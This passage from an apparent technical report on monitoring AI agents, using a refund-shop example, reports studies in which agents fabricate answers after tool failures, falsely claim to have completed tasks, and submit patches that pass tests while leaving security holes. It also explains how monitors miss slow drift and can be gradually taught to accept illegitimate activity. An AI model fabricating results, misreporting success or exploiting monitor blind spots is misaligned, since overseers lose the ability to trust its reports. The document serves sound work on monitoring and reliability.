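### A baseline that follows slow change

Many monitors refit their baseline continually so that growth in traffic or a new product range does not set off alarms. This also makes them adapt to a problem that grows slowly. Suppose the shop compares each hour with the average of the past seven days, and the hourly number of runs with tool errors rises by one each week. After 16 weeks it has tripled from 8 to 24. The seven-day average is never more than about 0.5 behind the current rate, so each hour looks almost normal. The three-sigma limit has also risen, from 16.4 to about 38.

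With the original baseline, the fixed limit of 17 would have raised an alarm in about one hour in ten by the fourth week, and in more than nine hours in ten by the sixteenth. But a fixed baseline produces false alarms when normal behaviour changes for good reasons. The shop could keep both baselines and have someone compare the current average with the original one every month.

An attacker can exploit an adaptive baseline. Axelsson noted in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that an attacker could gradually teach a self-learning security system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary. At the shop, a fraudster could start with small doubtful claims and increase them a little each week.

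Something similar can happen within one run. Dubey's monitor predicts each step from the steps before it, so each step stays close to the prediction if an agent moves away from its task very gradually. The monitor usually caught abrupt changes of goal, but every monitor he tested that relied on surprise at individual steps missed slow drift.

### Averages that hide a small group

Suppose 5% of the shop's refunds go to one type of payment card, and the card company changes its interface. The error rate for these refunds rises from 2% to 12%, while the rate for the rest stays at 2%. The overall error rate rises only to 2.5% (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12%).

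The mean rises from 8 errors an hour to 10. The alarm fires at 17, a count now reached in about one hour in 40. The first alarm would therefore take about 40 hours on average, and more than half of all days would pass without one. When an alarm did come, the person on call would see 17 errors, most of them ordinary timeouts, and might well dismiss it.

A separate daily count of errors for the card type shows the problem immediately. It covers 480 refunds, with a normal mean of 9.6 errors and an upper limit of 18.8. After the change the mean is 57.6, so the count is far above the limit practically every day.

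Longer periods help even without separate counts. For all refunds together, the daily mean rises from 192 errors to 240 and the limit is 233, so about two days in three would raise an alarm. That is much better than the hourly chart, but it doesn't show where the problem is. Separate counts do, and they don't have to produce many false alarms. If the shop divided its traffic into 20 equal groups with a daily limit for each, together they would raise about one false alarm every 12 days. The main difficulty is choosing the groups in advance. If the fault affects only one card type in one country, and the shop counts by product category, the averages hide the fault again.

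Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that, from 5 August 2025, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The errors were concentrated among certain users because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server. About 30% of people who used the coding tool Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

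Two more bugs appeared in late August, both on servers using Google's TPU chips. The three bugs had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Together they looked like "random, inconsistent degradation", and users' first reports were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. The company's evaluations did not show the decline either, partly because the model often recovered from single mistakes.

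Something similar happened in spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Three changes between 4 March and 16 April each affected a different part of the traffic. One repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and engineers took over a week to find the cause. In both years, user complaints led the company to investigate. As at the shop, a large fault in a small group looks like a small fault across the whole.

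### Rare failures and the review load

Even a threshold from plenty of clean, recent data can be unusable because healthy runs so greatly outnumber failures. Suppose the shop has a bad month in which 0.5% of runs fail, or 48 a day. Its monitor has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 29 of the 48 failures and also flags 478 of the 9,552 healthy runs. Precision is therefore

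`0.005 × 0.60 / (0.005 × 0.60 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 5.7%`

At five minutes each, the day's 506 alarms take 42 hours to check.

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm only by the accuracy of the test and ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson applied the idea to computer intrusion detection, using the example of a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one healthy record in 100,000, 66% of the records it flags come from intrusions. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share is still 58%. But if it wrongly flags one healthy record in 1,000, the share falls to 2%, even with perfect detection. When failures are this rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines whether an alarm is worth reading.

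Axelsson assumed that a security officer would not accept more than 50% false alarms, and he considered even that figure generous. No experiments on intrusion alarms existed, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) returned to the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and concluded that the problem persists. He thinks the field still lacks a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

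Naagarajan and Streif found the same problem with AI agents. Their best combination of scores caught 63% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its precision on their test runs was 98%, but only because 87% of those runs were failures. Precision would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% failed. A stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, raises these two precision figures to 38% and 10% but lowers the detection rate to 58%. All these numbers are uncertain because the thresholds come from only 21 successful runs.

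The stricter threshold reduces detection only slightly in that case, but the shop would need a much stricter one. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for healthy runs and failures, and starts from the monitor that detects 60% of failures.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Failures caught, of 48 | Alarms a day | Precision | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
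| 5% | 60% | 29 | 506 | 6% | 42 |
| 1% | 33% | 16 | 112 | 14% | 9 |
| 0.5% | 25% | 12 | 60 | 20% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 12% | 6 | 15 | 37% | 1.3 |

One person working eight hours can check 96 alarms. To get down to that number, the shop has to raise the threshold until the monitor catches about 31% of failures, or 15 a day instead of 29. This looks like an improvement to the staff, because they get fewer alarms and a larger share of them are real, but they do not see the 14 additional wrong refunds a day.

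Whether to tune a threshold to reduce false alarms depends on how much harm a missed failure would do. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) advises against it in computer security, because it risks missing real attacks. The paper describes a detector for attackers who use a system's own legitimate commands. In practice, the detector produced far more false alarms than its developers had expected, but they still preferred to have analysts sift through more alerts.

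The advice to set a low threshold only works if there are enough analysts to read the alerts. Security operations centres often have too few, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*. They describe analysts who receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and who routinely miss critical ones. They put the share of staff with burnout at 71%.

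Srikumar and Nguyen suggest matching the amount of monitoring to the risk. The shop could keep the 5% false-alarm rate only for its most expensive refunds. If these are 2% of all runs, they produce about ten false alarms a day, which take 50 minutes to check, and the detection rate for these refunds stays at 60%.

Some monitors produce a manageable number of alarms. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months and received about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day and at most one per 10,000 runs. Many of these alerts came from the company's own deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but the detection rate remains unknown because employees can report only the cases they notice.

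### Ranking runs instead of raising alarms

A score with low precision can still help people decide which runs to read first. If the shop's reviewer sorts the day's runs by score and reads the top 96, she will find about 15 of the 48 failures. Ninety-six runs picked at random would contain half a failure on average. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their own monitor this way, to aid human review rather than replace it.

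Ranking also avoids some of the calibration errors. If a new model raises every score by the same amount, a fixed threshold produces thousands of alarms, but the 96 highest-scoring runs remain the same. However, the length of the queue no longer signals trouble. On a day with 500 failures the reviewer still reads 96 runs, so the shop has to track how many of those are bad. A ranking at the end of the day also comes too late to stop any payment.

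*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is too expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. Waiting could suit the shop's customer accounts, where several doubtful claims may build up over weeks, but not a single refund that the agent pays within seconds.

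The shop could also keep the low threshold and send the 506 alarms to an LLM judge before a person sees them. Dubey had planned on a judge that would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy runs, but the one he measured caught 55% and wrongly flagged 5%. At the measured rates, about 41 alarms would remain, 16 of them real. Raising the threshold until only 41 alarms remained would leave about ten real ones. The judge therefore helps even at its measured accuracy, provided that its mistakes are independent of the monitor's. Their independence is doubtful, because Dubey's judge missed most cases of corrupted context, which his monitor was good at catching.

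All these uses require a score that ranks failures above healthy runs often enough. For failures without a tool error, Naagarajan and Streif's activation score had an AUROC of only 0.624. If the scores were normally distributed, reading the 1% of runs with the highest scores would find about 3% of such failures, or one or two of the shop's 48.

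## Failures that leave the record looking normal

A failure is silent when no error or alarm about it reaches anyone who can act on it. If the refund agent pays the wrong amount, the failure is silent while nobody at the shop knows. It stops being silent when the customer's complaint reaches someone who can correct it, even if every chart still looks normal.

A failure can stay silent in three ways:

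| What the record contains | Example from the refund workflow |
|---|---|
| Normal events, although the outcome is wrong | The policy service returns the rules for another product category, and the agent pays a refund that the shop should have refused |
| An error that reaches nobody | The payment service rejects a refund and logs the reason, but no alert covers that log, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way |
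| Nothing | The program that sends the telemetry has crashed, so failed runs leave no events |

If the recorded events look normal, the shop needs information from outside the record, such as the list of payments that actually went out. If an error is recorded but nobody sees it, the shop already has the information and needs to get it to the right person. If events are missing, the monitor first has to detect their absence.

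*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a tool call that appears successful but returns information that is insufficient for the task, without adequate notice to the agent or the user. This definition covers the wrong policy rules but not the error in the unread log.

### Gray failure

Cloud engineers met this problem before AI agents existed. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, described incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in which customers had serious trouble while the failure detectors registered none. They define gray failure as a state in which at least one application finds the system it uses unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. Comparing the two views gives four cases:

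| | Observer finds no problem | Observer finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **User has no problem** | healthy, or a fault too small to matter yet | early warning, or a false alarm |
| **User has a problem** | gray failure | ordinary outage |

In one incident, a driver bug cut virtual machines off from the network. The monitoring program relied on heartbeats, signals a machine sends at fixed intervals to show it is still running. The heartbeats travelled over a local connection that the bug did not affect, so the machines appeared healthy until a customer complained.

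Gray failure also prevents automatic recovery, which depends on detecting the fault. A network routes traffic around a switch that has crashed, but usually not around one that drops packets at random. Spare switches can then make matters worse. With four core switches, a request that needs answers from 20 servers has a 99.7% chance of crossing any given switch (1 − 0.75²⁰), so a single bad one delays almost every request. Similarly, the refund agent retries after a timeout, and the shop could add a second policy service as a fallback, but neither helps if the first service promptly returns the wrong rules.

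Huang and colleagues recommend measuring something close to what users experience, for example by sending test traffic between servers. For the shop, that would mean checking whether the right amount reached the customer's account, because a payment call can finish without an error even if it didn't.

### Tools that return a wrong answer with a success code

Programs usually call each other through an API, a fixed format for requests and replies. On the web, a reply with status code 200 means success, but many APIs return 200 even when they have ignored part of the request. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a search by job level and company size. The query returned 28,417 results when written as the vendor expects. It returned none with `vice_president` instead of `vp`. It returned 160,884 with the size range written as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the same number as a search with no size limit.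 Every reply had code 200 and no error message.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large. Some APIs also dropped a filter when its value had a typo, or returned fewer records than requested without a warning. Eleven of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

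Suppose the shop automatically refunds only customers with fewer than three past refunds. The agent queries the order service for a customer's refunded orders, but filters on `state` instead of `status`. The service ignores the unrecognized filter and returns all 14 of the customer's orders instead of the one that was refunded. The agent counts 14 refunds and refuses a valid refund, yet the trace contains only successful calls.

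Language models rarely detect a faulty tool when its output looks normal. Dip and colleagues had agents count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, using a service that sometimes ignored or misread a condition. Seven open models gave the right count in 85% of fault-free runs on average, but a wrong count in 74% of faulty ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 99% of fault-free runs and wrong in 89% of faulty ones. Greater ability does not help much because the wrong number is correctly formatted and repeating the query returns the same number.

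Agents cope better with faults that they can recognise. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced nine types of fault into tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. Four agents made 2,100 runs. They reached the right answer in 46% of them, and in 37% they reported that the data was unavailable or gave no answer. In the remaining 17% they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. Two types of fault had very different effects:

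| Fault | Correct answer | Honest failure | Fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returns only part of the data | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| The operating system denies access | 7% | 78% | 15% |

In one partial-data run, an agent added up only half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750. Fault type affected fabrication more than model choice did, but together they explain only about a tenth of the variation. Much therefore depends on the task and on chance.

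In these experiments, when a call failed visibly and the fault was a lasting one, agents that repeated the call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for agents that repeated it at most once. A monitor that counts retries would therefore flag mostly runs in which the agent admits the failure anyway. When the data was partial or garbled, the agent usually accepted it and carried on, leaving no extra steps for a monitor to count. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion.

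Clearer error messages help when a tool returns no usable value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) measured how often agents in this situation answered dishonestly, either by stating a value anyway or by making up an excuse for not giving one. Depending on the prompt, they did so between 10% and 25% of the time. Almost everything turned on whether the tool's reply made clear that the call had failed. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state the agent could report cut dishonest answers by a factor of about ten. In the counting experiment by Dip and colleagues, a similar sentence allowing the answer "cannot be determined" had almost no effect by itself, probably because the agents had a plausible number and no reason to doubt it.

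### Agents that report success falsely

Users notice the problem in a gray failure, but a false success can mislead them. In a false success, the agent reports that it completed a task although the state of the system shows otherwise, such as when it confirms a refund that it never made.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often this happens in two public collections of agent runs. The larger, from the benchmark tau2-bench, contains 9,876 runs in which agents from eight model families serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program compares the final database state with the correct one, so the outcome does not depend on what the agent wrote. By this test, 1,730 runs failed.

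Advani then sorted the failed runs by the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" marked a false success, and phrases such as "I'm unable to" marked an honest failure. Runs with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as unclear. A manual check of 200 runs agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of cases.

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
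| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

About one in ten of all airline and retail runs were false successes. Among failed runs alone, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it acts, but in these runs it tended to explain why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

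In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can act on the system and check its state, while in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change it. If this explains telecom's low rate, workflow designers could add a second party who can check the system's state as a strong defence against false success. But telecom is the only such domain, with 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways, so Advani makes no causal claim.

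The second collection, AppWorld, consists of tasks in simulated personal apps, such as those for payments and music. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database, so no one has to interpret its wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 1,425 (76%) claimed success. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the collection, because the other two write "success" whenever they finish, regardless of the outcome. The models are also old (GPT-4o is among the newest). The result confirms that false success is not limited to customer service, but 76% is not a good estimate for current agents.

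### Why the LLM judges were misled

False successes contain few unusual events, and LLM judges that read the whole conversation detected them poorly in Advani's tests. Advani ran five judge models, with five different prompts, on about 300 of the tau2-bench runs. The best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of the others were between 0.48 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Staff who read the 10% of runs that the best judge rated most suspicious would find 13% of the false successes, compared with 10% for a random sample of the same size.

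Advani attributes this to the agents' confident wording. Judges gave runs with phrases such as "successfully updated" failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted a problem, whatever the actual outcome. In AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, the judges seem to have taken a long series of calls as evidence of work done, even though some of those calls only read data and could not have completed the task.

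The wording of the closing message is probably only part of the explanation, because Sonnet's AUROC rose only from 0.576 to 0.640 when Advani removed that message. Naagarajan and Streif, who got an AUROC of 0.433 from a smaller judge on an earlier version of the benchmark, note that success depends on the final state of the database. Some tasks require no change to it, so a correct run and a run with a forgotten step can end in the same polite hand-off. On their account, the transcript doesn't show whether the run succeeded. Missing information doesn't fully explain the low scores either, because Sonnet still scored only 0.632 when it had the complete task specification and the tool results.

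The judges were also old. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the newest of the five, Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so some of the agents under test were newer than every judge. The results therefore set no upper limit for stronger models. Later tests with other judges give a mixed picture:

- In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), language models judged 292 runs by web agents, with the text of the final page in view. When they accepted a run as successful, they were right in 77–89% of cases, but they recognised only 35–65% of the real successes. These judges were too strict, whereas Advani's were too trusting.
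- Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, introduced single faults into the runs of a simulated support desk. A fairly small judge that read only the request and the final reply flagged 34–76% of runs with faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the corresponding healthy runs just as often, so the apparent detection rate meant nothing. When it read every step and had instructions to check each one, it separated faulty runs from healthy ones perfectly.
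- *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes why judges accept failed runs on phones. Sometimes the final screen merely resembles the right one. In other cases the agent completed part of the task, or ignored a condition such as "cheapest".

A judge's success therefore depends heavily on what it can read and what it has to look for. But the perfect score comes from a scripted support desk with simple faults. Prompting the judge to go through each turn barely helped on the more realistic tau2-bench runs.

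A much simpler detector did better there. Advani trained it on the words in the agents' closing messages, using runs with known outcomes. It had an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, and 72% of false successes were among the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious. Half of those flagged runs were false successes, but false successes made up 7% of the test data. If all 48 daily failures in the shop's bad month were false successes, the detector would catch about 35 of them and raise over 500 false alarms a day. It also depends on vocabulary, and its AUROC dropped to just under 0.70 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse.

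### Patches that pass their tests

When AI writes code, automated tests can check the result. But a patch can pass those tests and still leave a security hole, because most tests check whether the code works for ordinary users rather than whether an attacker can abuse it.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 security tasks to seven agent frameworks and obtained 1,030 usable results. A security scanner and a risk score flagged 252 patches that had passed the functional checks, and manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures. In almost half of these, the agent had left out a necessary protection. In one task, for example, the code passed outside input to a shell command, which lets an attacker run commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless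 input, so the patch passed.

In about a third of the confirmed cases the agent had introduced a new vulnerability, and in the rest its defence was incomplete. The incomplete defences had the highest average risk score. A visible but weak defence can also mislead a human reviewer, who may assume someone has already dealt with the problem.

Many of these frameworks include a second agent that reviews the code, but it rarely flagged the hole. All agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On 26 of the tasks, three or more frameworks left the same type of weakness, which suggests that a reviewing agent may miss what the coding agent missed when both use the same model. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the model from the effects of the tasks and prompts. Bai and colleagues chose tasks to cover many kinds of failure, so 170 out of 1,030 is not an estimate of how often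 agents write insecure patches. The study reviewed only patches that the scanner or the risk score had flagged, so it could not find holes that both had missed.

### Errors that reach nobody

The failures described so far produce no error that a monitor could detect. In working systems, many errors do exist somewhere but never reach a person. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu runs. The system carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as a nightly digest of news and notes, and sends the results by chat message. Most of the failures occurred while all of its 4,286 automated tests and 827 configuration checks were passing.

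Wu sorts the incidents by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A watchdog's alarm about its own failures did not work under the older command shell on the production computer |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
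| Error swallowed or stripped of its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Invented content | 4 | A language model turned error messages into news |
| Omitted step, or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

In the "502" case, an error lost its explanation as it passed through three programs. A provider refused requests because the day's free quota had run out, and its reply said so. The first program wrapped that reply in a general gateway error, the second discarded the text inside, and the third passed on only the code and its standard name. An alert arrived on two consecutive days but contained nothing that would help anyone fix the problem.

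Alarms can also fail together. During a nine-hour outage of the assistant's message gateway, a quiet-hours filter suppressed the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. A second program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. The shop would have the same weakness if its alerts about the payment service depended on that service.

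In the invented-content cases, the error reaches the user in disguise. The best-documented one went as follows:

1. A nightly job sent about 290 notes to a language model in batches and asked for interesting signals.
2. A malformed character in one text cut a request short, and the receiving program answered with an error message, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The script wrote its diagnostic messages to the same output channel as its results, so the error messages went into the store of signals.
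4. A second model call, which had instructions to find connections between the signals, produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models, and the crisis did not exist.
5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as part of the usual digest.

Every program in this chain worked as its author intended. The most important repair was to send the diagnostic messages to a separate channel. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" and considers it worse than gray failure because the user receives false evidence that all is well. It requires an unusual set-up, in which a model reads raw output from other programs and nobody checks the result before it goes out.

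Wu gives the silent periods as 13 hours to 60 days, apparently leaving out the nine-hour outage. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved a note in a file whose name had a special meaning for the system. From then on, the model answered every message with a code word that the gateway removed before delivery, so the user got no replies. In the 60-day case, a backup failed because the operating system denied it access. The same restriction blocked some of the diagnostic tools, and their empty results counted as normal. The longest silences generally came from mismatches between simple parts, such as a schedule and a list of jobs.

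A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures, by noticing, for example, that "this digest looks shallow". Automated tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test catches at once doesn't count as silent. A retrospective review of 15 incidents found that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance. Checks added afterwards would mostly or fully prevent 13 of them from happening again.

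Reading the output works well for a system that produces a few dozen messages a day, but much less well for the shop. With ten failures in 9,600 runs, an employee who reads 96 random runs a day would find one failure every ten days on average. She would also have to look up each order, because the conversations look fine.

The study describes one system on one computer over eight weeks, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped him build the system, wrote and classified the incident reports without an independent check. Claude also drafted the paper. The owner acknowledges that he may be unusually attentive, which would raise the share of failures that a reader found. The collection includes only failures that somebody eventually discovered, so the longest silent failures could last much longer than 60 days. The individual cases are more useful than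 the statistics, and the incident reports are public.

### Checks against facts

In most of these failures, the record looks normal but the result conflicts with a fact that a program could look up or calculate. A deterministic check uses ordinary code to compare the result with that fact, so it needs no baseline, threshold or language model.

Dubey used one such check, recomputing totals, to catch 60% of failures. He also wrote a second check that confirms the agent made every call the task requires. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs.

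Because he had written the checks after looking at those failures, Dubey collected 120 new runs and applied the checks unchanged. Detection fell slightly, to 54% for the totals check and 93% for both checks together, again without a false alarm in 64 healthy runs. On runs of a different model, Llama 3.1, the checks caught all 110 failures without adjustment, whereas the statistical monitor had needed a new baseline. The first two sets produced no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 220 false alarms a day at the shop. The tasks also suit this method unusually well, since each ends in a sum and has a known list of required calls.

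These checks compare the answer with what the tools returned, which may be wrong. The shop can also compare the agent's confirmations with the payments that left the shop's account. A confirmation without a matching payment is a false success. Comparing each payment with the order price would also catch the refund of 8,150 on an item that cost 81.50. Advani likewise recommends checking the actual state of the system when the stakes are high.

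A program can sometimes detect a wrong tool result without knowing the right one. SilentGuard, the system that Dip and colleagues built, sends extra queries whose results have to add up. For any condition, the records that meet it and the records that do not must together make up the whole:

`N(refunded) + N(not refunded) = N(all orders)`

For the customer with 14 orders, one of them refunded, the service should count 1 refunded order and 13 others, which add up to the total of 14. If the service ignores the filter, it returns 14 for both counts, and they add up to 28. SilentGuard then withholds the number from the agent. On the faults it was designed for, this reduced wrong answers by the seven open models from 74% to 1.7%, mostly because the agent said it could not determine the count. Correct answers also fell, from 16% to 2%.

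Withholding the number matters because a warning alone often did not stop agents from reporting it. When the program only told the agent that the result had failed a check, the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, but 70% of answers were still wrong. Allowing agents to answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning to 18%, though the figure for one model was still 59%. A failure may therefore remain silent if only the agent receives the alarm.

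Kaynar and colleagues also had more success checking answers with code than with a language model. An early version of their monitor used a language model to judge whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. The later version uses code to look for the stated values in the tool results and recompute totals, and a language model supervises the steps after an error. This version reduced fabricated answers from 17% to 11% and raised correct ones from 46% to 56%.

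So many fabrications remain partly because a recomputed total is only as accurate as the data behind it. The agent that added up half the rows added them correctly, so a check on its arithmetic would pass. Dubey concludes that no telemetry can reveal a wrong value in the right format, and that finding one requires an outside reference.

SilentGuard also misses errors that a service repeats in every query, because the numbers still add up. On six new types of fault, some of which repeated in this way, 24.5% of answers were wrong with SilentGuard's checks and 61% without them. SilentGuard also cannot check a condition that the agent left out.

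The outside reference also has to be independent of the agent's sources. If the shop's nightly comparison gets its rules from the same policy service that gave the agent the wrong ones, it will pass the same wrong refunds. Some decisions also have no reference that a program could check. When a customer writes that she "only tried the headphones once", someone has to decide whether they count as used, and even if that decision is wrong, the payment will match the order, the ledger and the confirmation.

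## What happens when events are missing

A monitor can score only the events it receives, and several programs between the refund agent and the alarm can lose them. The effect depends on which event is lost. Under the shop's rule that `check_policy` must come before `issue_refund`, a missing `check_policy` span causes a false alarm, which someone investigates. If the `issue_refund` span is missing, the rule has nothing to match, so a refund made without a policy check raises no alarm.

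### Where events go missing

Some steps never produce an event, either because nobody wrote the code to emit a span for them or because the agent bypassed that code. Suppose the shop also gives its agent a general tool for running scripts. If a script calls the payment service directly, the money still moves, but the trace contains only `execute_tool run_script`. Whole environments can also be missing if nobody has connected them to the monitor.

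Once created, a span waits in a buffer inside the agent's program, which sends spans in batches. The engineers on the CNCF site do this in the background so that a tool call never waits for the tracing service. If that service is unreachable, they lose telemetry but the agent keeps working. According to the comments in Debian's *batch_span_processor.go*, a file from OpenTelemetry's Go library, the buffer holds 2,048 spans by default, and the library drops any that arrive when it is full. At 76,800 spans a day, the shop would fill it after about 38 minutes of an outage. A company with a hundred times the traffic would fill it in 23 seconds. The library can instead wait until there is room, but then a broken tracing service could hold up refunds.

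Spans may then pass through OpenTelemetry's Collector, a separate program that gathers telemetry from many sources, processes it and forwards it. The Collector also has a queue and drops data when the queue is full. An operator can make it block instead, but Dash0, a vendor of monitoring software, warns that a long blockage backs up into the applications until they drop data themselves, often without counting the loss. The Collector logs a message when it starts dropping data, but OpenTelemetry's *Internal telemetry* explains that this log is sampled by default. In each ten-second period, the Collector writes the first ten messages and then only every hundredth, so a burst of 1,000 messages leaves 19 in the log.

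Event losses are unlikely to be random. Telemetry queues overflow when traffic is heavy or the network is failing, and tool calls tend to fail at the same times. The missing events may therefore include a higher proportion of failures than the recorded ones.

Other events arrive but are recorded in the wrong trace. Each span carries the identifiers of its trace and its parent span. When the refund agent hands a doubtful case to the fraud agent, it has to pass these identifiers along, or the fraud agent's spans will start a new trace. If that happens and both agents pay the customer, each trace contains only one payment, so a rule against paying twice in one run raises no alarm.

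Events can also arrive too late to be counted. An alarm that runs at 11:00 and counts errors since 10:00 misses any still in a queue. Grafana, whose software displays telemetry and raises alerts, suggests ending the period a minute before the check runs. That allows for short delays, but not for a queue that is half an hour behind.

### How sampling hides failures

Operators also discard events on purpose, because storage costs money. Suppose the shop keeps 10% of its runs, chosen at random, and five runs fail in a day. The chance that the sampler discards all five is

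`0.9⁵ = 0.59`

so on 59% of days the monitor has no failing run to read. The result depends on both the share of runs kept and the number of failures:

| Runs kept | 5 failures a day | 10 failures a day | 48 failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% of days without a failing run | 90% | 62% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | practically none |

The monitor also misses some of the failures it reads. If it detects 60% of those in a 10% sample, each of the day's five failures has a 6% chance of raising an alarm, and on 73% of days none of them does. Sampling does less harm over longer periods. In a week with 35 failures, the chance of keeping none is 2.5%, so the sample will usually contain an example of a recurring failure within days, but it is a poor basis for alarms that are needed within hours.

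Alarms on counts also get worse. In a 10% sample, the mean number of runs with tool errors falls from 8 an hour to 0.8, and the three-sigma limit becomes four errors. If the error rate doubles, the alarm takes 13 hours on average to fire instead of 2.3, and false alarms rise from 2.4 to six in 30 days. If nobody lowers the old limit of 17, the alarm will almost never fire. The shop can avoid this by counting errors before it samples.

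The monitoring system could also wait until each run ends and keep every run that recorded an error. That would keep runs with timeouts and rejected payments. But a refund paid under the wrong policy rules records no error, so its run still has only a 10% chance of being kept.

### What an alarm does with no data

When no data arrive, the state of an alarm depends on a setting. In CloudWatch, the monitoring service of Amazon's cloud company AWS, an alarm is in one of three states: OK, ALARM or INSUFFICIENT_DATA. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* describes four settings. For an alarm that needs three high readings in a row, CloudWatch retrieves the five latest points. If all five are missing, the result is as follows:

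| Setting | How CloudWatch treats a missing point | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| `missing` (the default) | as missing | INSUFFICIENT_DATA |
| `ignore` | it leaves the alarm as it was | the previous state |
| `breaching` | as beyond the threshold | ALARM |
| `notBreaching` | as within the threshold | OK |

Suppose the shop counts tool errors in five-minute periods, and its exporter, the program that reports the count, sends a number only if there was at least one error. AWS recommends `notBreaching` for metrics of this kind, which is sensible while the exporter works, because no number then means no errors. At 14:00 the exporter crashes. At 14:30 the payment service starts to reject every refund. Four hundred runs an hour fail, but no numbers arrive, so the alarm shows OK all afternoon.

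With `ignore`, the alarm would also show OK, its state before the crash. The default setting would change the state to INSUFFICIENT_DATA, which helps only if someone has set up a notification for that state. In *Why is the default behavior of embedded service module cloudwatch alarms*, a customer of Gruntwork, which supplies ready-made cloud configurations, reports receiving no alarm during a brief outage. The alarms used the default setting.

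The `breaching` setting would raise an alarm by about 14:25, before the payment service failed. But it would also raise false alarms, because about half of all five-minute periods in the healthy workflow contain no errors, and five of them in a row would turn up in about ten of the day's 288 checks. The shop can prevent these false alarms by having the workflow send a zero when there are no errors. A missing number then means that something has broken.

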